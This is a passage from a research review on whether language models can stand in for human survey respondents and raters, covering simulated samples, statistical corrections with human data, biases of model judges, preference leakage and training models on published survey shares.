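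Chen and colleagues also examined what happens when simulated answers are used to identify the group that holds a view most strongly. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times as large as the real ones. The simulated answers pointed to the wrong group in about half of the American cases and most of the international ones. In up to 41% of the international cases, the simulated groups differed by at least 25 percentage points when the real groups differed by ten or less.

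Some exaggerations follow familiar stereotypes. In Ma and colleagues' data, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals, but the gap among simulated respondents was about 56 points. Women were also five points more likely to like country music, a less stereotypical difference that almost disappeared in the simulation.

A model can make people within a group more alike while also moving the groups further apart. Both errors raise η², the share of variation in answers that lies between groups. Each error can be measured with the results in *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). The study used 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona for each respondent from 31 of their own answers. These answers gave the person's country, circumstances and 21 personal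 values, such as the importance of tradition. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions as that person.

Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict the answers from the persona. The table splits the variation in the answers into the part the regression predicted and the rest, with the total human variation set to 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
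| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Differences between personas were two to three times too large, and differences between people with the same persona were less than a third of their real size. Gemini's overall spread was nearly right, so a researcher who checked only that would have noticed little wrong.

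Suchecki and Florès use the term "over-determination" to describe how simulated respondents give roughly the answer expected of someone with their profile. The simulated answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the predicted answer for each profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the answers of the real person each persona was based on.

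Step 4 of the procedure, repeating the simulation, doesn't restore the missing disagreement. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as the same person, the variation in its answers was only 12% of the leftover human variation. This variation is also random, whereas two real people with the same profile differ in lasting ways.

The models also relied heavily on whichever part of the persona was closest in meaning to the question, such as caring for nature when the question was about climate change. Personal values accounted for 37% of the predictable variation among real people, but 53% for Gemini and 70% for GPT-5-mini. The prompt always listed the values just before the question, which may have contributed. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential trait for each question, the next-ranked trait became the most influential in 13 of 15 cases. The models also had biases that the personas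 don't explain. For example, 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real people.

### Where simulations come close

Models do much better at estimating how a whole population answers. Chen and colleagues asked them to state a probability for each option instead of choosing one. On the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human shares was 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for single answers. On the international questions, the divergence was about 0.04 for the three models that reliably gave usable output. Meister and colleagues also recommend having models state percentages.

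The same models were poor at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On the American survey, the table and the best model were both right 59% of the time. On the international survey, the table was right 39% of the time, and no model exceeded 28%. Someone who already has survey answers to a question therefore gains nothing from simulating the respondents individually.

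Lam and colleagues describe the averages in their Singapore simulation as moderately faithful. The typical error was 0.37 standard deviations when the model answered all the questions at once. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that error would be about 18 percentage points, far too large for an opinion poll. The errors were smaller on ethical questions than on immigration. Simulated Singaporeans averaged 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 2 when asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, while real Singaporeans averaged 0.5.

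Some of the best results come from consumer research. Suchecki and Florès describe work by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. The model generated free-text reactions, which the researchers converted to a rating scale by comparing them with reference statements. The simulated ratings ranked the product ideas about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would have. However, Tigre and Souto note that the simulation did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity.

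Language models also predict answers to familiar questions more accurately. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) found an error of about four percentage points on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, and errors of 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Their publisher, Verasight, sells human survey samples and so has an interest in the result, but the pattern is plausible because a model's training data may include many published polls on presidential approval and can't include any on a new question.

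Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on an American election survey and found severe sensitivity to prompt wording and weak results for subgroups. So a good match with human responses can depend on a lucky choice of prompt. According to the Pew Research Center, studies have also found that models represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much members of the public disagree with each other.

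### Giving the model more to work with

If a short list of traits leaves too much out, a researcher can give the model more information about each person. Park and colleagues built simulated individuals from two-hour interviews with real Americans, and these predicted the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey more accurately than personas based only on demographics. But predicting individual answers well doesn't guarantee that the simulated group is realistic as a whole. Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park and colleagues left for later work the question of how attitudes relate to one another across the sample.

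More information about a person is not enough by itself. Suchecki and Florès cite a project that built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 studies, the average correlation between a twin and its human was about 0.20. Twins with all this information were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 74.6% for twins with only demographics. Interviews may help because people explain what matters to them in their own words. However, the two projects used different questions and measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

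Another option is to use a base model, which has not had instruction or preference training. Suchecki and Florès cite research on Pew survey data in which base models came closer to human answers, and better preserved differences between demographic groups, than the same kind of models with that training. This fits the earlier evidence that such training narrows a model's range of answers.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

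Tigre and Souto distinguish two reasons a simulated average can be wrong. The panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or the model may give the wrong answers for them. Suppose a population is half young and half old, and 60% of young people and 40% of old people support a policy, so true support is 50%. If the panel is 80% young, and the model puts support at 70% among young people but is right about old people, the simulated average is 64%. Weighting the panel by age brings this down to 55%. The remaining error comes from the model's answers, and detecting it requires data from real people.

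Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to estimate that error. The researcher surveys n real people and also has the model answer as each of them. The average difference between the real and simulated answers then corrects the average of a much larger simulated panel of N people:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

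Here f(x) is the model's answer for a person with traits x, and y is a real person's answer. If 52% of the people in the human sample support a policy but 61% of their simulated counterparts do, the model overestimates support by 9 points in that sample. If 62% of 10,000 simulated people support the policy, the corrected figure is then 62 − 9 = 53%. The model's average error cancels out, however large it is, provided both samples represent the same population.

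The remaining question is whether this is more precise than simply averaging the human answers. With a very large simulated panel, the uncertainty depends on how much the differences y − f(x) vary from person to person:

Var(y − f) = Var(y) + Var(f) − 2ρ × SD(y) × SD(f)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The average figures from Suchecki and Florès for Gemini give a rough idea of the result. With the human variance set to 1, the simulated variance is 0.872 and ρ is 0.28, so the differences have a variance of about 1.35. The corrected estimate would therefore be *less* precise than one that ignored the model.

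A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the simulated answers only as much weight as the data justify. At best it reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², or about 8% in this case, so a thousand real respondents plus unlimited simulated ones would give the same precision as about 1,085 real respondents. The reduction grows quickly as the predictions improve, and a correlation of 0.7 would halve the number of real respondents needed.

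An ordinary regression can also predict answers from the same traits. In Suchecki and Florès's data, a regression fitted to human responses explained 19% of the variation in people's answers from the persona, more than twice the saving from Gemini. However, it was fitted to 14,000 people, and a regression fitted to a few hundred would do worse. The language model's advantage is that it needs no human answers to make its predictions.

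Correcting a model's estimates for the whole population can also make them less accurate for individual groups. Suppose a model estimates support at 60% for both men and women, when the truth is 40% for men and 60% for women. The overall correction subtracts ten points from everyone, which makes the national figure accurate but the estimate for women ten points too low. Tigre and Souto report a real example from Krsteski and colleagues, in which PPI++ reduced the error for non-Hispanic white people by 45% but increased it for women by 59%. Correcting each group separately avoids this problem, but it requires a human sample from every group, which developers were hoping not to need.

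The human sample must also be sound. Tigre and Souto tested a related correction that adds weights for how likely people were to respond. In their simulations, it worked when willingness to respond depended only on recorded traits, as long as they had correctly modelled either who responded or how people answered. When willingness depended on the opinion itself, the method's 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. For example, if people avoid surveys because they distrust institutions, adding simulated respondents will not show how common that distrust is.

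### Uses the evidence supports

Lam and colleagues recommend silicon samples only for exploratory work, such as generating hypotheses and testing questionnaire wording. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because real people answer the final survey. Even so, if a model's answers change when a question is reworded, the change may reflect the model's sensitivity to prompts rather than a difference people would notice.

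Simulations can also help researchers decide which ideas to test on people. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in which models' predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. Researchers with several versions of a vaccination message, for example, could use such combined forecasts to choose which ones to test in an experiment.

Suchecki and Florès go further and endorse comparisons between broad segments of a population. Chen and colleagues provide evidence against this, since their models often identified the wrong group as the strongest supporters of a view. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, so the endorsement is consistent with his commercial interest, but the finding that simulated people resemble their profiles more than real individuals runs against it.

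For pluralistic alignment, a model's stated percentages can give a rough first estimate of how a country divides on a well-polled question. The evidence doesn't support using simulated people to represent a small group, to show how opinions combine within a person, or to find views that few people hold. Chen and colleagues advise checking any simulation against real answers and simple statistical predictions before relying on it, but a developer with enough human data for that check could often use the statistical predictions instead. Simulation would be most useful for questions that no survey has asked, but the check is impossible for those questions, and Morris and colleagues found the largest errors there.

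## Training on preferences generated by models

Simulated respondents tick options on a questionnaire, but preference training needs choices between written responses. Language models can make those choices too, which developers call AI feedback. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects a set of prompts.
2. One or more models write at least two candidate responses to each prompt.
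3. A model called the judge picks the better candidate. Its instructions may contain a rule, such as preferring the less harmful response, or a persona prompt.
4. The developer trains another model on the choices, with the same methods as for human preference data.

Constitutional AI introduced training on model-generated preferences in 2022. A model chose the less harmful response, while people still chose the more helpful one, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025). In UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, models both wrote and judged the responses. *FairJudge* (2026) still cites it as a leading example of large-scale preference data.

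By 2025 and 2026, AI feedback was routine. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) attributes its growth to the low cost of each extra judgment. Lambert writes that the models that provide this feedback now also evaluate finished models and score responses against written rubrics, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. Most developers don't disclose their data, so the exact share of training that uses AI feedback is unknown.

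*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which human raters found models trained on AI feedback at least as good as those trained on human feedback. Whether a model acting as a judge can choose as older women or Brazilians would is a separate question, and the evidence on it depends on how much human data the judge's choices are based on.

### Judging on behalf of invented people

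In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used human data only to decide who the simulated raters should be. They drew combinations of traits from individual records in the American Community Survey and had GPT-4 discard inconsistent ones, about 8.5% of the total. They then added personality scores, values and quirks, and GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas.

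The prompts were 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 had classed as controversial. For each pairing of a persona with a prompt, GPT-4 first answered without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona. Castricato and colleagues recorded the rewritten answer as the preferred one. The dataset has 317,200 pairs of answers, 200 for each persona.

Castricato and colleagues assumed that a persona always prefers the tailored answer, so they made the dataset without having anyone choose between the two answers. When GPT-4 played the personas, it picked the tailored answer 96% of the time. Real people may be less predictable. In the YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues, Americans usually picked the default reply over value-laden alternatives, although those alternatives weren't tailored to the person choosing.

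Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of 80 people recruited through Prolific, who each read one of 20 personas and answered ten questions as that persona would. They measured agreement between GPT-4 and the majority answer for each persona using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most values fell between 0.6 and 0.8, which shows that people and GPT-4 read a character description in much the same way. But the participants were imitating the personas, so a student and GPT-4 could agree about a retired farmer because they share a stereotype of farmers.

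As with the digital twins, more detailed personas may not help. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that they did not systematically bring simulated preferences closer to real ones. Many of the model's reasons read like impersonal guidelines, whereas people described their feelings.

### Mixing simulated ratings with real ones

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, started from real ratings and used a model to fill gaps in them. Their system, DEM-MoE, predicts the score a particular rater would give a text. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that selects two or three of them based on the text and the rater's identity and traits. This lets different experts specialise in how different groups judge texts.

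Some groups had supplied few ratings, so Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate how people with given traits would rate texts, then trained DEM-MoE on various mixtures of simulated and human ratings. The table compares the average error of the simulated ratings, in points on the rating scale, with the error from always guessing the dataset's average rating. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

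| What people rated | Agreement between human raters | Error when guessing the average | Error of simulated ratings | Effect of adding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.49 | Helped |
| Offensiveness of comments | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Helped |
| Politeness of emails | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Little change |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.02 | No benefit |

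Synthetic ratings didn't help with judgments of doctors, even though people disagreed about doctors as much as they did about offensive comments. Xu and colleagues conclude that synthetic ratings help most where people disagree, and suggest that doctors are an exception because judging them depends on personal experience of healthcare. Their table also fits a simpler explanation, that adding simulated ratings helps when they are more accurate than guessing the average, and not otherwise. A developer can check the accuracy of simulated ratings in advance with a modest human sample.

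Xu and colleagues found that adding ratings from randomly chosen personas improved predictions more than adding ratings from a carefully selected mix of typical and dissenting ones. Another version gave more weight to simulated ratings from rare groups and from groups whose human ratings the model had matched well. Calculating those weights requires human ratings from the same groups, so the method can supplement a human sample but not replace it. Xu and colleagues advise against ever substituting synthetic ratings for human ones in such personal tasks.

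### Turning survey answers into preference data

PLURAL, the dataset by Agarwal and colleagues, takes the opinions themselves from people. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts and personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services.

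They then sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and question group, one of three models received the person's traits and answers and wrote five triplets, each containing a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For someone who had rated family as far more important than work, the prompt might ask whether to accept a promotion in another city, and the preferred response would argue for staying. A second step expanded the short responses into chatbot-style answers.

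Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets in total, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups by five triplets gives 410,000. The sample closely matches each country's demographics, but 100 people are only enough to estimate the share who hold an opinion to within about ten percentage points. Adding more triplets per person doesn't make that estimate more precise.

Converting the answers to triplets preserved much of the information. A simple classifier choosing among five countries correctly identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original answers and 78% from the triplets, compared with 20% by chance. The spread of values within each country also stayed close to the original.

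Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from the data by using DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. Each copy answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much they favour competition or planning ahead. The target scores came from GLOBE, an older study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average distance from the target by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%.

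The survey answers account for a good part of this gain. For India, Agarwal and colleagues used the same procedure to make a second dataset from invented personas. It reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same amount of survey-based data.

A blind test with 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan gave more modest support. Participants read pairs of answers and picked the one more typical of values in their country. The 104 people who compared PLURAL's models with the original Llama chose PLURAL's answers 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the difference in Brazil could be due to chance. The other 72 compared PLURAL's models with models trained on the Community Alignment data, and chose PLURAL's answers 62% of the time in India but only 52% in Brazil.

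These rates probably exaggerate the everyday difference, because Agarwal and colleagues used the 36 dilemmas on which the automatic scores differed most. The question about typical values also measures whether people recognise a national tendency, not whether they prefer the answer. Most participants in India and Brazil were men under 40, who may misjudge what older people in their country think.

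The trained models also kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Supervised fine-tuning kept 30%, so part of the loss comes from DPO rather than the data.

### How a judge's bias reaches the trained model

GPT-5 Mini wrote some of PLURAL's triplets and also scored the automatic test. Agarwal and colleagues found that its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but one was from the same company as GPT-5 Mini and the other, DeepSeek V3.2, had also written triplets. The blind test is therefore the more convincing evidence.

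Using the same judge to train and evaluate a model risks circularity. Suppose people are evenly divided between blunt and gentle answers, but the judge picks the gentle one 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, a model that started with an even split will give gentle answers more than 99.9% of the time after training on the judge's preferences. If the same judge then compares the trained model with the original, it will prefer the trained model in about 60% of cases. The developer will see an improvement, even though people would prefer the trained model in only 50% of cases.

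Biases are common in models used as judges. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* lists preferences for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for text by models similar to the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that most of the judges were severely affected, including capable ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human raters have biases too, but these partly cancel out across many raters, whereas a single judge applies the same biases to every pair.

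In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge model favors a model trained on the judge's own responses. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on 30,000 responses by GPT-4o and another on responses by Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own responses exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that copy. If the average were 50%, a score of 23.6% would mean that the related judge gave the copy a win rate of about 62% and the other judge gave it about 38%.

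| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no effect when paired with each other. Where the effect did occur, it grew steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training set. It was smallest for mathematics and larger for writing and other questions without a single right answer, which is a problem for work on opinions.

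Much of the bias comes from style. When another model paraphrased the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not identify which answers came from their own students, so asking them to flag those answers would not work. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut its bias, measured against human judgments, from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

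Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written answers and used GPT-4o and Gemini only to choose between responses. A model thus seems to pass on less when it only chooses between responses than when it writes them. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that preference data often change a model's displayed values very little. But PERSONA and PLURAL both rely on models to write the responses.

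Values can also pass from one model to another through text that never mentions them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on OpinionQA questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained smaller models from three families only on the first models' answers to tasks without explicit opinion questions. The smaller models still picked up the first models' leanings.

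Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a related but less certain result, "subliminal learning". A model told to love cats generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, an efficient training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so it may not happen in other kinds of training.

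Adding balanced human data afterwards may not undo an inherited leaning. Liu and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B political leanings of varying strength, then trained them further on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed the leaning. DPO on an even mixture left it largely unchanged, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to lose it. The answers were multiple-choice, so the proportions may differ for conversation.

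Human labels don't guarantee a neutral reward model either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

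Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both base models with identical preference data. The two reward models became similar only after roughly 100,000 pairs, and one trained on a third base model, Qwen, still differed after that many. The entire Community Alignment dataset is only a little over twice that size, so a small group would rarely supply enough data to override the base model. The test covers single words and mainly two kinds of value, and leanings on specific political questions might be easier to change.

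### Consistency mistaken for agreement with people

Evaluations can lack human data too. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) introduces Demo-SafetyBench, a set of 43,050 prompts labelled with traits such as age, race and education. Gemma 7B, GPT-4o and Llama 2 7B rated how unsafe each prompt was, given those traits. Naseem and colleagues report high reliability (0.87) and low demographic sensitivity (0.12) for GPT-4o, and conclude that this kind of evaluation is demographically robust.

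The 0.87 is easy to misread as agreement between raters. It is an intra-class correlation for GPT-4o alone:

ICC = (variation between subjects) / (variation between subjects + variation within subjects)

The subjects are 14 areas such as hate speech and financial crime. A model that gave every hate speech prompt 0.8 and every financial crime prompt 0.6, regardless of content, would score a perfect 1. Agreement between the three models was much lower, with an average rank correlation of 0.46.

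Demographic sensitivity measures how far a model's average scores differ between groups. Naseem and colleagues treat a low value as good, but whether it is good depends on how much the groups' opinions actually differ. If 70% of one group and 40% of another found a conversation unsafe, a model that predicted 55% for both would have a sensitivity of zero and be wrong about each group by 15 percentage points. The figure of 0.12 is also hard to reconcile with the measure's definition, the variance of the group averages. GPT-4o's listed averages range from 0.36 to 0.46, so their variance would be about 0.0025 at most.

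Naseem and colleagues left out human ratings to avoid the biases of a rater pool. But their prompts came from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people had rated each of 350 conversations. Xu and colleagues calculate that agreement among those raters was low (an alpha of 0.24). A comparison with their ratings could have shown whether GPT-4o's small differences between groups were accurate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, gives reason to doubt that they were, because it reports that model judgments compress human disagreement.

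### What synthetic preferences can establish

Synthetic data is well suited to testing training methods. Researchers who write the simulated raters' preferences know what a method should recover, so a method that fails to recover them is faulty. PERSONA lets researchers repeat such tests exactly, which they couldn't do with a panel of people. In one test, models given no information about the persona produced suitable answers only about 5% of the time. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because real preferences may be less tidy than invented ones.

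Models can also supply scenarios, as in PLURAL. If a survey respondent values obedience in children, a model can turn that answer into a dozen situations a parent might ask about. People still need to check that the respondent would take the stated side in each situation, since the survey didn't cover them. Agarwal and colleagues checked a selection by hand for faithfulness to the survey answers, but the respondents never saw the triplets.

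Neither generating more labels nor comparing several judges can reveal how many people hold a view or how far a judge departs from them. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves, for a model of biased annotators, that their votes determine each annotator's bias relative to the others but not the overall level of bias. If five judges all favour long answers, their votes show which judge favours them most, but not how long people want answers to be. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* therefore combines AI labels with human ones to correct the bias. Pluralistic alignment would require human labels from each group the model is meant to represent, as with simulated survey answers.

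## Training on survey results

Pollsters have already collected the opinions of many groups, and a developer can train a model on the published results without candidate responses, raters or a judge. The model learns to predict what share of a group chooses each answer to a question, rather than which answer to prefer.

### Learning shares instead of winners

Each training item has three parts: a survey question with lettered options, a description of a group, and the share of the group that chose each option. The developer reads out the model's option probabilities, as OpinionQA did, and compares them with the survey shares using a loss called cross-entropy:

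loss = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

Here P(y) is the share of people who chose option y, and Q(y) is the model's probability for it. In the example of the car-free streets, the residents' shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. These are the losses for five possible predictions:

| Broad expansion | Exemptions | Current access | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.030 |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.051 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 |
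| 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.305 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 2.313 |

For any question, the loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the real shares, because cross-entropy equals a fixed amount set by the human answers (1.030 here) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human and predicted shares, which is zero only when the two match.

A language model gives each option a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to an option's score is Q(y) − P(y), the model's probability minus the survey share, so training lowers the score when the probability is too high and raises it when the probability is too low. The scores stop changing when the probabilities match the shares. Preference training with a small β instead pushes a 60–40 split towards 100–0. Cross-entropy training would do the same if the developer recorded only the most popular answer, as some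 earlier projects did, because P would then be 100% for broad expansion.

### Predicting American groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models in this way on SubPOP, a dataset they built from American polls. Its training set has 3,229 Pew questions with answers from 22 groups, such as Southerners or Democrats, giving about 70,000 question-group pairs. They tested the models on OpinionQA, whose Pew polls they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers.

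| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, best persona prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, after training | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best persona prompt | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, after training | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

An even split across the answer options would score 0.178 on OpinionQA, so persona prompts hardly helped the smallest model. Training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% by these averages, although Suh and colleagues report up to 46%. The trained models were still about three times as far from the public as one sample of respondents is from another (0.031).

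The gains were similar for all 22 groups, probably because each group supplied the same number of training items. They also extended to groups missing from the training data. The smallest model had seen no answers broken down by age, yet the distance between its answers and those of people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. It also responded to the group named in the prompt. When the researchers named the wrong level of education, its error grew with the gap between the named level and the real one, as it does when one human group's answers are used in place of another's. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

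A quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. That would be about 80,000 survey questions if the groups stayed the same. They also leave open whether the method works for combinations of traits, such as older women without a degree, for which human data is scarcest.

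### Predicting countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same method to 65 countries in the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries, and kept the remaining countries and one block of questions for testing. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

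Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score across the tests from 0.613 to 0.823. The trained model handled new countries better than new questions, scoring 0.881 on familiar questions in African countries it had not seen and 0.777 on new questions in countries it had seen. Training also raised its score on a separate Pew survey from about 0.61 to 0.76.

Cao and colleagues then replaced the country in each prompt with a random other one. The trained model still scored 0.786, so more than four-fifths of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country. The model had mostly learned how people everywhere tend to answer such questions. On new questions, naming the right country added only 0.02 to 0.03. Even this may overstate the value of naming the country, because a prediction for the wrong country can be worse than a worldwide average. The predictions also varied less between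 countries than the real answers did. The researchers advise against using any of these models to simulate surveys yet.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict a group's answers from examples of its answers to other questions. The network trains on many groups, each time receiving some of a group's answers and predicting the rest. It can then adapt to a new group from 15 to 20 examples without further training. Its predictions scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method's for American groups and 8.4% higher for 14 countries. Putting the same kind of examples in an ordinary prompt made the language models' predictions worse. Group Preference Optimization suits a developer who can afford a short survey of a neglected group but not thousands of questions.

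### How much of the gain is lower confidence

Instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, so almost any method that spreads out their answers will bring them closer to the answers of a divided public. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) measured how much of the improvement this explains. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 70% of the OpinionQA questions and tested it on questions it had not seen.

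The baseline was a single temperature adjustment, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. This makes the probabilities more even but never changes their order. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before any change, 0.17 with the best single temperature, and 0.13 on unseen questions after training. Adjusting the temperature, which uses no information about any particular question, therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that training did. The further improvement from training is better evidence that the model learned something about opinions.

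Jo also trained on each of eight topics separately and tested on the others. With one exception, training on any topic improved predictions on every other topic, though lower confidence alone could produce this improvement. The largest gains were between related subjects: from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to the place of technology in everyday life. A developer who lacks survey data on a subject would do best to look for polls on a related one.

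The training had side effects. The OpinionQA model became less accurate on most of the subjects Jo sampled from a general knowledge test. Jo also trained a model on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." That model cut off about a third of its short stories early and wrote jokes without punchlines, probably because the training answers were only a few words long and it learned to stop early. Its joke set-ups were more varied than before the training.

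### Methods that need less opinion data

The simplest method corrects a model's predictions without training the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression that converts the model's percentages into estimates of human ones. If options that the model gives 60% typically get 40% from people, the regression lowers the model's figure accordingly. The researchers then rescale the results to add up to 100%. One to ten survey results were usually enough to fit the regression.

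Across 15 models and three surveys, the correction raised the OpinionQA alignment score by an average of 16.3 points out of 100. Most of the gain came from methods that build a distribution from a few single answers. When the five main models stated percentages directly, the gain was only about five points. The correction used one regression for all groups, so it helped some and hurt others. The average score rose from 74 to 85 for Central America and Mexico but fell from 86 to 84 for Northern Europe. Describing the group in the prompt brought no consistent benefit.

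Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use no opinion data at all. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model picks the traits that matter for a question, always including age and gender.
2. The method combines the traits into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. It multiplies the shares, so if 10% of a country is over 70 and 40% has a degree, it assumes that 4% is both. This is wrong wherever traits go together.
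3. A model invents several perspectives for each group, and a model predicts an answer distribution from each perspective.
4. The method averages the distributions within each group and then across groups.

On GlobalOpinionQA and a set of its health questions, the distance from the human answers was 8% to 26% lower than with Modular Pluralism. When only one perspective was invented per group instead of several, the distance for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on the countries with detailed data. Some of the benefit of using several perspectives may again come from averaging many confident predictions into a less confident one.

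Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. Weighting by size would give the correct national shares if the predictions for each group were right, so this result suggests that some predictions were wrong. Wu and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, but did not establish why.

They also reran the method of Cao and colleagues on their own split of the questions. It beat Demographic Pluralism on one of four models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it did worse than naming the country in the prompt, so training on survey shares does not always succeed. This was a single run by the developers of a rival method, who may not have found the best settings for Cao and colleagues' method.

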